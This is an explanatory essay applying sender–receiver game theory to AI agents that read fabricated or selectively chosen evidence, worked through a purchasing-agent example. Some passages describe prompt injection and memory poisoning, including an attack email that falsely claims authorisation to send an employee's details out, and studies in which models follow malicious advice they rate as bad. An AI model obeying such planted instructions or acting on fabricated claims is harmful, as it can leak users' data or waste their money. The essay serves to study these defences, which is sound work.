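# Can greater reasoning ability protect an AI agent from cheaply fabricated evidence?

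## What does it mean to receive evidence that someone can fabricate?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web, calling other software, sending messages and buying things. Most of what an agent knows about the case it is deciding comes from text that other people wrote, and some of those people gain or lose depending on what it decides. For example, a supplier who wants an order may have written the product page, some of the reviews and the certificate that a purchasing agent reads. Economists studied such situations, which they call sender–receiver games, long before language models existed. They worked out fairly precisely when a careful reader can learn something from an interested party and when being careful doesn't help.

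### How an agent comes to know things

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies list five parts of an agent: a language model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and a planning procedure. Outsiders can write into several of these.

Search results give outsiders the most opportunity to plant fabricated evidence. A research agent, which searches, reads sources and writes an answer or report from them, may go through hundreds of pages for one question. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security of Deep Research Agents* that third parties rank those pages, any publisher can decide what they contain, and the text then goes straight into the model's context, the working text from which the model produces its next step. Someone who wants to influence the result can publish a page, edit a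 popular page that somebody else runs (such as a forum thread or an encyclopedia entry), or get an entry into the search results directly.

Fabricated evidence can also come through tools, since a tool can return any text, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. It can also come in messages from people and, increasingly, from other agents. Stored memory is a less obvious source. An agent that saves a false claim may later read it as part of what it already knows, without a record of where it came from. *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, an article in The Decoder, describes a scheme in which Google DeepMind researchers put the poisoning of an agent's stored documents in its own class.

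An agent can retrieve a page without accepting what it says. Luo and colleagues distinguish failures in what an agent fetches from failures in what it believes, and they note that most existing systems leave the model to judge credibility. These systems therefore depend heavily on the model's judgment, and it is natural to hope that a better model will judge better.

### A purchasing agent and its suppliers

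In economics, a *sender* chooses what evidence someone else sees and may gain from the resulting decision. The *receiver* sees the evidence and decides. A *signal* is anything the receiver observes and can learn from, such as a page, a certificate, or a tool output. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) gives the standard form of the basic game. The state of the world is random, and only the sender sees it. The sender picks a message, and the receiver sees the message and picks an action. Each party's payoff depends on the state and the action.

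Take a purchasing agent as the receiver. Of the suppliers it meets, 40% are reliable and 60% are not, and each supplier knows which it is. The payoffs per supplier are these:

| | Agent buys | Agent does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable supplier (40%) | agent +1, supplier +1 | agent 0, supplier 0 |
| Unreliable supplier (60%) | agent −1, supplier +1 | agent 0, supplier 0 |

Every supplier, reliable or not, wants the sale. Without further information, an agent that buys would get 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, so it does better to buy nothing and get 0. An agent that could see each supplier's true quality would buy only from the reliable 40% and get 0.4 on average. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.4 per supplier, and no certificate, audit or second opinion can be worth more.

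We now add the certificate. Reliable suppliers hold a genuine one at no cost. Unreliable suppliers can *fabricate* one, meaning they can produce a signal that looks like evidence of something that isn't true. How much the agent should trust a certificate depends on how many unreliable suppliers fabricate one.

The tool for working it out is Bayes' rule. The agent's *prior* is its probability for a claim before it sees the signal, here 0.4 for "this supplier is reliable". Its *posterior* is the probability afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* connects them: it is how much more probable the signal is if the claim is true than if it is false. In odds,

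posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose all reliable suppliers show a certificate and a quarter of unreliable ones do. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 0.25, or 4, which raises the prior odds from 2 to 3 to 8 to 3, a posterior of about 73%. Buying is worthwhile whenever the posterior is above one half, so the agent should buy. With this prior, that threshold requires a likelihood ratio above 1.5. If every unreliable supplier also showed a certificate, the ratio would be 1 and the posterior would stay at the prior of 40%, however official the document looked.

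Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, have names for these patterns. A sender's policy is *fully revealing* if each state leads to its own message, as when no unreliable supplier fabricates. It is *noninformative* if the message does not depend on the state at all, as when they all do. The case in between, where unreliable suppliers sometimes show the reliable suppliers' certificate and sometimes show nothing, is what they call misinformation. (They study senders who announce their policy in advance, but the labels describe the policy and fit other cases too.)

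The quarter was an assumption; real suppliers choose whether to fabricate. Whether fabricating is profitable depends on whether the agent buys based on a certificate, and whether the agent should do that depends on how many suppliers fabricate. Because each side's best choice depends on the other's, game theorists look for an *equilibrium*, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own.

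Outside the model, people rarely compute likelihood ratios. They rely on something like the inference that *Phantom Evidence* (2026) places at the root of trust in scientific claims, which is that if something looks convincing, it is probably true. This inference is reliable only to the extent that things that look convincing tend to be true. Documents that looked convincing used to tend to be true partly because a convincing forgery took skill and time, but generative AI can now produce convincing forgeries at almost no cost per item.

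### A false belief, or no way to tell

One way fabrication can hurt a receiver is by giving it a false belief. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with fireflies. A firefly approaches a new patch of forest, where there is a mate with probability 1/3, a predator of another species with probability 1/6, and otherwise nothing. At first, mates flash a signal and predators don't, so a flash means that a mate is certainly there. Then the predator evolves the same flash. The approaching firefly still concludes that a mate is certainly there, flies in, and dies.

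Over many generations the fireflies adapt, and on seeing a flash they now assign probability 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator, which is exactly right. Updating correctly has removed their false belief but has not restored their ability to tell mates from predators. The flash was their only means of doing so, and it has a likelihood ratio of one between the two.

The purchasing agent loses 1 each time a false belief leads it to buy from an unreliable supplier. If it can't tell which suppliers are reliable, it misses purchases it should have made, losing up to the full 0.4 per supplier. Reliable suppliers also lose sales, despite holding genuine certificates, because other people forge certificates.

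One commenter under the essay objected that lies can still work even when they are "priced in". Suppose that of every 100 people, 49 are good and honest, 49 are evil and honest, and 2 are evil and lie. Asked whether they are good, the 49 good people and the 2 liars say yes. A listener who reasons perfectly then gives anyone who says yes a 49/51 chance of being good, about 96%, so the liars still gain the trust they wanted. Another commenter replied that strategic evil people would all lie, in which case a yes would carry no information. Each is right under their own assumptions. A well-calibrated receiver can still be fooled by an individual fabricator while fabricators are rare, and something other than the receiver's reasoning has to keep them rare.

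When recordings become easy to fake, a politician caught on a genuine tape can say it is a fake. The lawyers Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the phrase "liar's dividend" for this advantage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expresses it in Bayesian terms as one minus the probability that a recording of that kind is genuine. The dividend therefore grows as people expect more fabrication, even if nobody has faked anything in the case at hand. *Real Fakes* makes a related philosophical point, that fakes can interfere with a person's knowledge by undermining the warrant for their beliefs, even if those beliefs stay true.

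### Fabricated facts, planted instructions, and true facts chosen to mislead

A forged certificate is a false claim about the world, and if it works, it does so by changing what the agent believes. A page can also contain commands to the agent, such as "ignore the other suppliers" or "send the payment here." Such a command is a *planted instruction*, which the security literature calls indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as malicious instructions that a third party, neither the user nor the AI, puts into the conversation.

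Planted instructions and fabricated evidence need different remedies. An agent could in principle ignore every instruction in what it reads and lose little, because a planted instruction has no authority, whatever it contains. But the agent has to take facts from what it reads, or there would be no point in reading. Luo and colleagues observe that manipulation without instructions gets past defences that look for instructions.

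In practice the two mix. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) reproduces an attack email that asks the recipient's assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside system, and supports the request with the false claim that the assistant has full authorisation to do so. OpenAI concludes that for filters that screen an agent's inputs, detecting a well-developed attack of this sort becomes the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

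People can also mislead without fabricating anything. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give an example in *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, where an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) model this in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* with a sender who has *N* pieces of genuine evidence and can show at most *K*. In the equilibrium they study, the sender shows the *K* most favourable pieces. As *N* grows with *K* fixed, the amount the receiver can learn eventually shrinks to nothing.

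Suppose that, instead of certificates, suppliers show genuine test reports, and that a reliable supplier passes any one test with probability 0.9 and an unreliable one with probability 0.2. If a report chosen at random is a pass, it has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 and raises the agent's estimate of the probability that the supplier is reliable from 40% to 75%. If each supplier instead runs ten tests and shows only its best result, an unreliable supplier has at least one pass to show about 89% of the time. The same genuine report then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12 and raises the agent's estimate from 40% to only 43%.

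Human receivers partly correct for a sender's selection of evidence. In Farina and colleagues' laboratory experiment, receivers grew more sceptical as the sender had more evidence to pick from, but they stayed too optimistic. Selecting true evidence may also do as much damage as fabricating it. In *Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025) used language models to write news articles that varied in slant and truthfulness. Fabrications moved readers' opinions a lot, but no more than a selection of true statements from mainstream coverage did. An agent might respond differently from these human readers. Still, an agent that detected every forgery would remain exposed to a sender with plenty of true material to choose from.

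### What "more capable" can mean

OpenAI also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering (manipulating people through deceit) better than a human would, but adds that relying on this is not always feasible or cost-effective. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on which of at least three abilities the extra intelligence consists of.

One ability is *inference*, drawing the right conclusion from the evidence given. For the purchasing agent, this means getting from a likelihood ratio of 4 to a posterior of 73%, or noticing that the dates on a certificate contradict each other. *Reasoning effort* is the amount of computation a model uses to think before it answers or acts, and increasing it improves inference more clearly than it improves the other abilities.

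The agent also has to model the sender's motives. This means asking who produced the certificate and what they gain if it is believed, then estimating how often an unreliable supplier would show one. The likelihood ratio depends on that estimate. An agent can do the arithmetic correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if it chose the ratio as though nobody were trying to sell it anything.

Current models can recognize bad advice when asked to rate it and still follow it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, gave six frontier models tasks such as picking the best of several online listings while avoiding a scam, with a second model offering advice. When the advice was malicious, the average success rate fell from about 71% to about 31%. Yet when the same models were asked to rate the advised action on a scale from −1 to 1, they gave bad advice −0.47 on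 average and good advice +0.54. A warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative raised the success rate by 18 percentage points, which suggests that the models failed partly because they didn't think to question the advice. *Under the Influence* also reports no significant correlation between a model's skill at a task and its success under malicious advice (r = .28, p = .25). This is limited evidence that the two are unrelated, because it rests on 18 pairs of model and environment, with four to ten tasks in each environment. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) similarly describes models that reliably spot fabricated statistics in isolation but treat them as valid when combining several sources.

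The remaining ability is *verification*, which means obtaining information about a claim through a channel that the sender does not control. The purchasing agent might ask the body that issued the certificate, or look the supplier up in a register that suppliers cannot edit. *Verification Required* (2026) studies the decision to verify in an experiment. The receiver is a language model whose prompt states what the sender stands to gain on each point. It can then spend a limited budget on tools that check particular claims. Its score is its accuracy minus the cost of checking.

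When an agent draws inferences from evidence or reasons about the supplier's motives, it is working with what the supplier chose to show, whereas verification adds information from outside that selection. A better reasoner may well think of more places to look and waste less money looking, but it cannot check a claim against records that nobody keeps.

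## What can reasoning recover when fabrication is free?

Suppose that a fabricated certificate costs an unreliable supplier nothing, and that the purchasing agent cannot tell it from a genuine one. All the agent can reason about is how common fabrication is. Let *f* be the share of unreliable suppliers who fabricate. Out of every 100 suppliers, 40 show a genuine certificate and 60*f* show a fabricated one, so Bayes' rule gives

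P(reliable | certificate) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6*f*).

A credulous agent buys from everyone with a certificate and earns 0.4 − 0.6*f* per supplier on average. A perfect reasoner who knows *f* buys only if this average is positive.

| Share *f* who fabricate | Posterior after a certificate | Credulous agent earns | Perfect reasoner earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
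| 2/3 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0 |

Until *f* passes 2/3, the two agents earn the same. The perfect reasoner knows that its purchases are getting riskier, but buying is still its best option. Above 2/3 it stops buying, which saves it 0.2 per supplier at *f* = 1. By then fabrication has lowered the credulous agent's earnings by 0.6 (from 0.4 to −0.2), so reasoning recovers a third of the loss. The other 0.4 is the value of knowing which suppliers are reliable, and reasoning about the certificates cannot recover it.

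Even the 0.2 depends on a good estimate of *f*, which the agent can get from the suppliers' incentives. If it buys because of a certificate, every unreliable supplier gains 1 by fabricating, at no cost, so they all do it and *f* goes to 1. The agent never buys in any equilibrium, because suppliers want the sale whatever their quality. Every message they send in equilibrium must therefore give them the same chance of a sale, since otherwise they would switch to the better one. (Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give this as a general property of senders whose preferences don't depend on the state.) If that chance were above zero, the agent would have to be willing to buy after every message, which requires a posterior of at least one half each time. But posteriors must average to the prior, which is 0.4, so the chance is zero. This result would change if fabrication cost the suppliers something.

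Out of every 100 suppliers, the 40 reliable ones each lose a sale worth 1 to them, which averages 0.4 per supplier across all 100. The agent loses the same amount, so the total loss is 0.8 per supplier. The unreliable suppliers, who caused the loss, also make no sales.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, made the classic version of this argument with used cars. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car should sell. But buyers can't see quality. At any price *p*, only owners of cars with quality below *p* offer to sell. The average car on offer therefore has quality *p*/2 and is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than the price, so no car sells. In Akerlof's market the owners of good cars leave because the price is too low, whereas here the price is fixed and the agent leaves. Akerlof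 concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives out, as well as the amount by which buyers are cheated.

### What more computation can add

A much more powerful agent would do no better with these certificates. The general reason is a theorem of information theory, the *data-processing inequality*. It concerns *mutual information*, which is the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. As Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it, if a source *W* produces data *X*, and someone computes *Y* from *X* by any procedure, deterministic or random, then

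I(*Y*; *W*) ≤ I(*X*; *W*).

Here *W* is the supplier's quality, *X* is the certificate, and *Y* is whatever the agent concludes from the certificate, however long it reasons. The agent starts with about 0.97 bits of uncertainty about each supplier, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Checking whether the supplier has a certificate removes all of it at *f* = 0, 0.57 bits at *f* = 0.2, 0.17 bits at *f* = 2/3, and nothing at *f* = 1. At *f* = 1, therefore, the agent can't learn anything about the supplier's quality by reasoning about the certificate.

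At *f* = 2/3, the certificate still carries information but is worth nothing to the agent, because information has value to a receiver only if it sometimes leads to a better decision. A supplier without a certificate is certainly unreliable, but the agent wasn't going to buy from that supplier anyway. Buying from a supplier with one would only break even.

The inequality still allows better reasoning to help in at least two ways. First, the agent may hold information it hasn't used. Suppose its memory includes a punctual delivery from last year, and such a delivery is three times as likely from a reliable supplier as from an unreliable one. That delivery alone would raise the probability that the supplier is reliable from 40% to 67%, enough to justify buying even if every certificate is worthless. The inequality limits only what the agent can learn from the certificate.

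Reasoning can also help when a document contains information the agent hasn't yet extracted. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives the example of intercepted, encrypted messages, which in the standard theory carry a great deal of information about the opponent's plans, even though someone who can't decrypt them learns nothing. It describes computation as creating "usable information" and says that this invalidates the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) puts it more carefully: processing creates no new information, so the inequality still holds, but it can make existing information more usable. The two papers differ mostly in their definitions. Standard mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computation, and Finzi and colleagues argue that this is why the theory fits real learners badly. The game-playing program AlphaZero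 started with only the rules of the game and a short learning algorithm, and after a lot of computation it played better than any human.

For the purchasing agent, then, the signal is the whole certificate, including its serial number and wording, and not just the fact that the supplier has one. If genuine serial numbers follow a rule that fabricators don't know, an agent clever enough to work out the rule can in principle use it to recognise fabrications. But if fabricators copy genuine certificates exactly, nothing in the document distinguishes the copies from the originals. Some differences may also exist but be too hard to detect. Finzi and colleagues describe pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short secret key into a long string of digits. Cryptographers believe that no one without the key can tell such a string from a truly random one in any feasible amount of computing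 time.

### When cheap talk still carries information

Economists call communication *cheap talk* when messages are free to send and nobody can check them. A certificate that anyone can fabricate for free is cheap talk, even if it looks official.

Cheap talk always has at least one equilibrium in which nobody learns anything. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender has no reason to make them informative, and if they aren't informative, the receiver is right to ignore them. Economists call this *babbling*. According to the lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, if one party's gain is always the other's loss, every equilibrium gives them the same payoffs as babbling. In the supplier game, a sale by a reliable supplier benefits both sides, but communication still fails because reliable and unreliable suppliers want the agent to believe the same thing.

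Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens when interests partly agree. Suppose the purchasing agent has already chosen a supplier whose quality it trusts, and the supplier knows better than the agent how much stock the agent will need. The true need is ω, a share of warehouse capacity, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The agent wants to order ω, but the supplier wants it to order a bit more, ω + *b*. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual order and the one it wanted. Economists call this the uniform-quadratic case.

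The agent can't rely on exact figures here. If it believed them, the supplier would add *b* to the true need. If it learned to subtract *b*, the supplier would add 2*b*, and so on without end. The agent can still rely on a coarse message such as "low", "medium" or "high", where each word covers an interval of needs and the agent orders the midpoint. A supplier can't shade "medium" upward by a little. It can only jump to "high", and if the order for "high" is far too large, it would rather tell the truth.

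This condition fixes the size of the intervals. At the boundary *t* between two neighbouring intervals, with lengths ℓ₁ and ℓ₂, the supplier must be indifferent between the two messages. The orders they lead to are *t* − ℓ₁/2 and *t* + ℓ₂/2, and the supplier's preferred order, *t* + *b*, has to lie exactly halfway between them. Hence ℓ₂ = ℓ₁ + 4*b*, so each interval is 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* intervals that together have length 1, the lowest has length (1 − 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*)/*N*, which is positive only if

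2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1.

With a bias of 1/20, at most three intervals are possible, because the value that must be below 1 is 12/20 for three intervals and 24/20 for four. With a bias of 1/4 or more, two intervals are impossible, so the only equilibrium is babbling, in which messages carry no information.

At a bias of 1/20, "low" covers needs from 0 to 0.13, "medium" from 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" everything above that. The supplier's advice is most precise when it goes against the supplier's own interest. It is also worth a lot: compared with always ordering half the capacity, the agent's average squared error falls by 81%. An agent that treated all advice from an interested party as worthless would throw this away. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that equilibria take this interval form, but the theorem is right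 and they supply a correct proof.)

Outside such simple cases, it can be hard to work out whether advice is worth listening to. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves that deciding whether any equilibrium gives the receiver more than it would get by ignoring the sender is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Extra computing power could therefore help somewhat. It has less room to help in a choice like the purchasing agent's, because the paper also shows that the equilibrium best for the sender is quick to compute when the receiver has only two actions, such as buying and not buying.

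### Do learning programs end up in these equilibria?

The theory assumes players who understand the game. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) tested whether much simpler players would reach the same outcomes. They had two reinforcement learning programs play a coarse version of the uniform-quadratic game, with six possible states, six messages and eleven possible actions. Each program kept a table of how well each choice had done so far, mostly took the best one, and experimented less over time. Neither program reasoned about the other. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias, and the programs' behavior usually stabilized within a million rounds.

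The programs settled into an equilibrium in nearly every case. The sender's messages carried less information as the bias grew, and for biases between 0.1 and 0.3 the amount matched either the most informative equilibrium or the next most informative one. Above 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this coarse version of the game. At small biases the programs did somewhat worse than the theory allows, since perfectly informative play appeared only when the bias was almost zero. With enough practice, then, two lookup tables communicate about as much as two perfect reasoners could. This suggests that the conflict of interest limits communication in this game much more than any lack of intelligence in the receiver does.

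Language models behave differently when they take the sender's role without any practice. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight models the state, the bias and the payoff rule, asked each for a short message, and collected 39,569 responses. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium. They mostly stated the true value plus their own bias, so with a bias of 0.12 and a true value of 0.50, the typical message would be "0.62". A receiver who knows this can subtract 0.12 to recover the true value. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

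This helps a receiver that faces such a sender today, but it may not last. The reasoning models could have played more strategically. When the prompt included the number of intervals in the equilibrium, they named a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other models almost never did. But strategy wouldn't have helped them in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each sender's own messages, so it undid any consistent exaggeration, and a vague message would only have left the sender worse off. Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show what the models would do where vagueness benefits the sender. A supplier that trained its sales model on completed sales would be closer to the setting of Condorelli and Furlan, in which the sender learned to be vague.

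### A sender that commits in advance

So far the supplier has chosen its message after learning the facts. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a supplier that instead commits beforehand to a rule for producing evidence and must report the result truthfully. Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction, facing a judge who wants to be right. Both initially believe that the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty. With no evidence the judge always acquits, and with a perfectly revealing investigation she convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can instead design an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. When it points to guilt, the probability of guilt is exactly one half, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She then convicts 60% of the time, although she knows that 70% of defendants are innocent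 and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

Now suppose a trade association issues the suppliers' certificates and collects a fee on every sale. It publishes its testing rule and cannot depart from it. It will certify every reliable supplier, and then as many unreliable ones as it can without putting the agent off, which means a share of 2/3. Out of every 100 suppliers, 40 reliable and 40 unreliable ones get a certificate. The agent buys from all 80, gains 40, loses 40, and ends up with exactly 0. (At a posterior of one half the agent is indifferent, and the model assumes that it then buys. An association worried about this could fail a few more unreliable suppliers and give the agent a tiny gain.)

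The agent reasons perfectly but gains nothing from its purchases. Bayes' rule guarantees only that its posteriors average out to the prior. Here the posterior is 0.5 80% of the time and 0 the other 20%, which averages to 0.4. Subject to that constraint, the association can arrange the posteriors however it likes. The agent's reasoning does limit the association, though. If the buyer were credulous, the association would certify all 100 suppliers and the buyer would lose 20, but a buyer who knows Bayes' rule forces it to fail 20 of them. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender gains at least as much with commitment as in any other communication game with the same preferences, so no pattern of messages could get a perfectly rational agent to buy from more than 80% of these suppliers on average.

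Commitment of this kind exists where an outside arrangement enforces it. *Bayesian Persuasion* gives examples including prosecutors, who must by law disclose evidence that favours the accused, and clinical trials, whose designs researchers must register before enrolling anyone. The commitment fails if suppliers can fabricate results freely. The 20 suppliers that failed the association's test would each fabricate a pass, *f* would rise from 2/3 to 1, and sales would fall from 80 to none. The suppliers as a group therefore lose from their own ability to fabricate, while the agent gets 0 either way.

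That zero depends partly on the example. Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, looked for limits on how much a receiver can keep when the sender has to persuade it of many things at once. They describe an AI as the sender and a human as the receiver, but the mathematics is the same with the roles reversed. There are *n* yes-or-no facts. The receiver scores a point for each one it guesses correctly, and the sender scores a point whenever the receiver guesses yes. Let *R*₀ be the receiver's expected score from the prior alone. If the sender uses a scheme that is optimal for itself, the receiver's expected score is at most

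(*n* + *R*₀)/2,

which is halfway between what it could get with no evidence and what it could get with perfect evidence. Since guessing from the prior is right at least half the time, the sender's evidence can never multiply the receiver's score by more than 3/2.

With 100 suppliers, the agent can guess "unreliable" every time and be right about 60 times. The bound allows at most 80 correct guesses, which is 20 more. Each extra correct guess is worth 1 in the purchasing game, so the agent can gain at most 0.2 per supplier, compared with the 0.4 that perfect information would bring.

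The agent gains nothing if each supplier's quality is independent of the others', because the association can treat every supplier separately and hold each posterior at the break-even point. If the qualities are linked, for example because several suppliers use the same factory, a message that leaves the agent just willing to buy from one supplier may reveal more about another than the association would like, and the agent can profit from that information. Weak links allow only a small gain. Yachbes and Tardos show that if every combination of facts is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the gain is at most 5 points in 100. They also construct a case with six linked facts in which the receiver scores 39/31 of its prior-only score, about 26% more. The largest possible ratio therefore lies between 1.26 and 1.5, and even that assumes that the sender breaks ties between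 equally good schemes in the receiver's favor.

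## How does the cost of fabrication change what evidence is worth?

Someone who fabricates a certificate usually has to produce the document, perhaps build a website to support it, and risk a penalty if a buyer finds out. Let *c* be the cost of a fabricated signal to the sender, as a share of what the sender gains if the receiver believes it. When *c* = 0, the purchasing agent earned nothing, however well it reasoned. Generative AI is pushing *c* towards zero. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) argues that courts, banks and newsrooms built their procedures around proofs that were expensive to fake.

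### Signals that cost more to those who lack the quality

Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) gives the standard account of why costly signals are informative. Spence asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education. In his example, education does not make anyone more productive. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, and the employer can't tell which is which. Reaching education level *y* costs a less productive worker *y*, in money and effort, but a more productive worker only *y*/2.

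If the employer pays 2 to anyone whose education reaches a bar *y*\* and 1 to everyone else, reaching the bar raises a worker's wage by 1. The less productive workers therefore stay below it if *y*\* is more than 1, and the more productive ones reach it if *y*\*/2 is less than 1. Any bar between 1 and 2 separates the two groups and confirms the employer's beliefs.

The employer can use education to tell the two groups apart only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it. The absolute cost matters less. If education became ten times cheaper for both groups, the employer could still sort them by setting the bar between 10 and 20, provided the scale goes that high.

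Signalling can also be wasteful. Without it, everyone would earn the average productivity. If the less productive workers are a minority, that average is above 1.5, while a more productive worker who clears the bar keeps less than 1.5 after paying for the education. The more productive workers would then be better off if nobody could signal.

### What a certificate is worth at each cost

In the supplier game, a reliable supplier gets a genuine certificate for free, while an unreliable supplier must pay *c* to fabricate one. A supplier either has a certificate or doesn't, so the agent can't require a stronger one.

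If *c* is above 1, fabricating costs more than a sale brings in, so nobody does it. Every certificate is genuine, so the agent buys from everyone who has one and earns the full 0.4 per supplier.

If *c* is between 0 and 1, only some unreliable suppliers fabricate certificates in equilibrium. If none did, the agent would trust every certificate, so fabricating would be profitable. If all did, the agent would stop buying, and each of them would lose *c*. Both sides must therefore be indifferent between their options. The agent is indifferent between buying and not buying when a certificate gives a posterior of one half, which happens when 2/3 of unreliable suppliers fabricate. An unreliable supplier is indifferent between fabricating and not fabricating when its chance of a sale equals *c*, so the agent must accept a certificate with probability *c*.

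| Fabrication cost *c* | Unreliable suppliers who fabricate | Chance that the agent accepts a certificate | Sales by the 40 reliable suppliers | Agent earns per supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 1 | none | 1 | 40 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.9 | 36 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2/3 | 0.1 | 4 | 0 |

Two thirds of unreliable suppliers fabricate certificates at any cost *c* below 1, so a certificate carries the same information at a cost of 0.1 as at 0.9. But as *c* falls, the agent accepts fewer certificates, and trade disappears as *c* approaches zero. Reliable suppliers bear this loss. The agent earns 0 at any cost below 1, so making certificates harder to forge doesn't help it unless the cost passes 1.

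Careful reasoning is worth 0.2 per supplier at any fabrication cost below 1, the same as when fabrication was free, because every unreliable supplier would still fabricate evidence if the agent were credulous.

The sudden drop at *c* = 1 occurs because every unreliable supplier has the same forging cost. Suppose instead that a fifth of them can forge cheaply and the rest would have to pay more than a sale is worth. Then only that fifth fabricates, and the agent accepts every certificate and earns 0.28. As forging tools spread, the agent's earnings fall steadily, reaching zero when two thirds of the unreliable suppliers can forge cheaply.

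The cost also depends on how many buyers see the same forgery. A forged certificate might cost as much as ten sales bring in. That is a bad investment if the supplier can show it to only one buyer, but if fifty buyers would each place an order because of it, *c* is 0.2.

### Exaggeration that a reader can undo

A serious objection to this pessimism is that, in lying-cost models, evidence can remain fully informative even when the cost of faking it is very low.

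Suppose suppliers report their quality as a number with no upper limit, such as how long a part lasts. Each extra unit of quality the agent believes in is worth 1 to the supplier. Overstating the truth by *x* costs the supplier (*k*/2)*x*², so each further unit of exaggeration costs more than the last. The supplier exaggerates until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, at *x* = 1/*k*. Every supplier therefore overstates its quality by the same amount, and an agent that knows *k* can subtract 1/*k* from each report to get the true value.

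When the supplier wanted the agent to order too much stock, nothing stopped the exaggeration from escalating, because exaggerating was free. Here, the rising cost of exaggeration stops it at a predictable point. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) explains that even honest suppliers have to exaggerate, because if one reported the true figure, the agent would apply the usual discount and think the supplier worse than it is.

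With *k* = 0.5, everyone overstates by 2, and with *k* = 0.01, everyone overstates by 100. The agent that subtracts the overstatement is exactly right in both cases, while a credulous agent is wrong by the full amount. In this model, then, good reasoning becomes more valuable as lying gets easier.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) proved in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* that such fully revealing equilibria exist under broad conditions if there is no upper limit on what the sender can claim. They also found that credulous receivers can take the place of a cost of lying. Suppose a financial analyst wants investors, on average, to value a share at $1 more than it is worth. Some investors believe the analyst's figure, and the rest work out the true value. If half of them are credulous, the analyst overstates by $2, which raises the average by $1. If only a tenth are credulous, the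 analyst overstates by $10. Overstating by more would raise the average too far, so the sophisticated investors can predict the overstatement and infer the true value. The credulous investors overvalue the share, and they do so by more when there are fewer of them.

*Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) adds two realistic features. The agreed way of reporting is imperfect, so even a literally true report contains some noise. The sender also faces separate penalties for departing from the literal truth and for leaving the receiver with a wrong belief. If only the first penalty applies, its size doesn't affect how much the receiver learns, as long as it is above zero. A smaller penalty only leads the sender to exaggerate more, and the receiver adjusts for that. If both penalties apply, the receiver learns more as the penalty for departing from the literal truth shrinks, because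 the sender is freer to correct for the noise in the literal report. As that penalty approaches zero, the receiver comes to learn everything the sender knows.

When the penalty for lying is exactly zero, the receiver learns nothing in this type of equilibrium. Bertomeu and Cheynel warn against taking the limit literally. As the penalty shrinks toward zero, the exaggeration and the sender's total penalties both grow without bound. In the simple example, each supplier spends 1/(2*k*) on exaggerating, which is 50 when *k* is 0.01. A sender who could decline to report would probably do so.

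### Senders who differ in ways the agent can't see

The agent can subtract the exaggeration from a claim only if it knows how large the exaggeration is. If a supplier claims 10, the agent can't tell from the claim alone whether the supplier has quality 8 and exaggerates by 2, or has quality 2, forges more cheaply, and exaggerates by 8.

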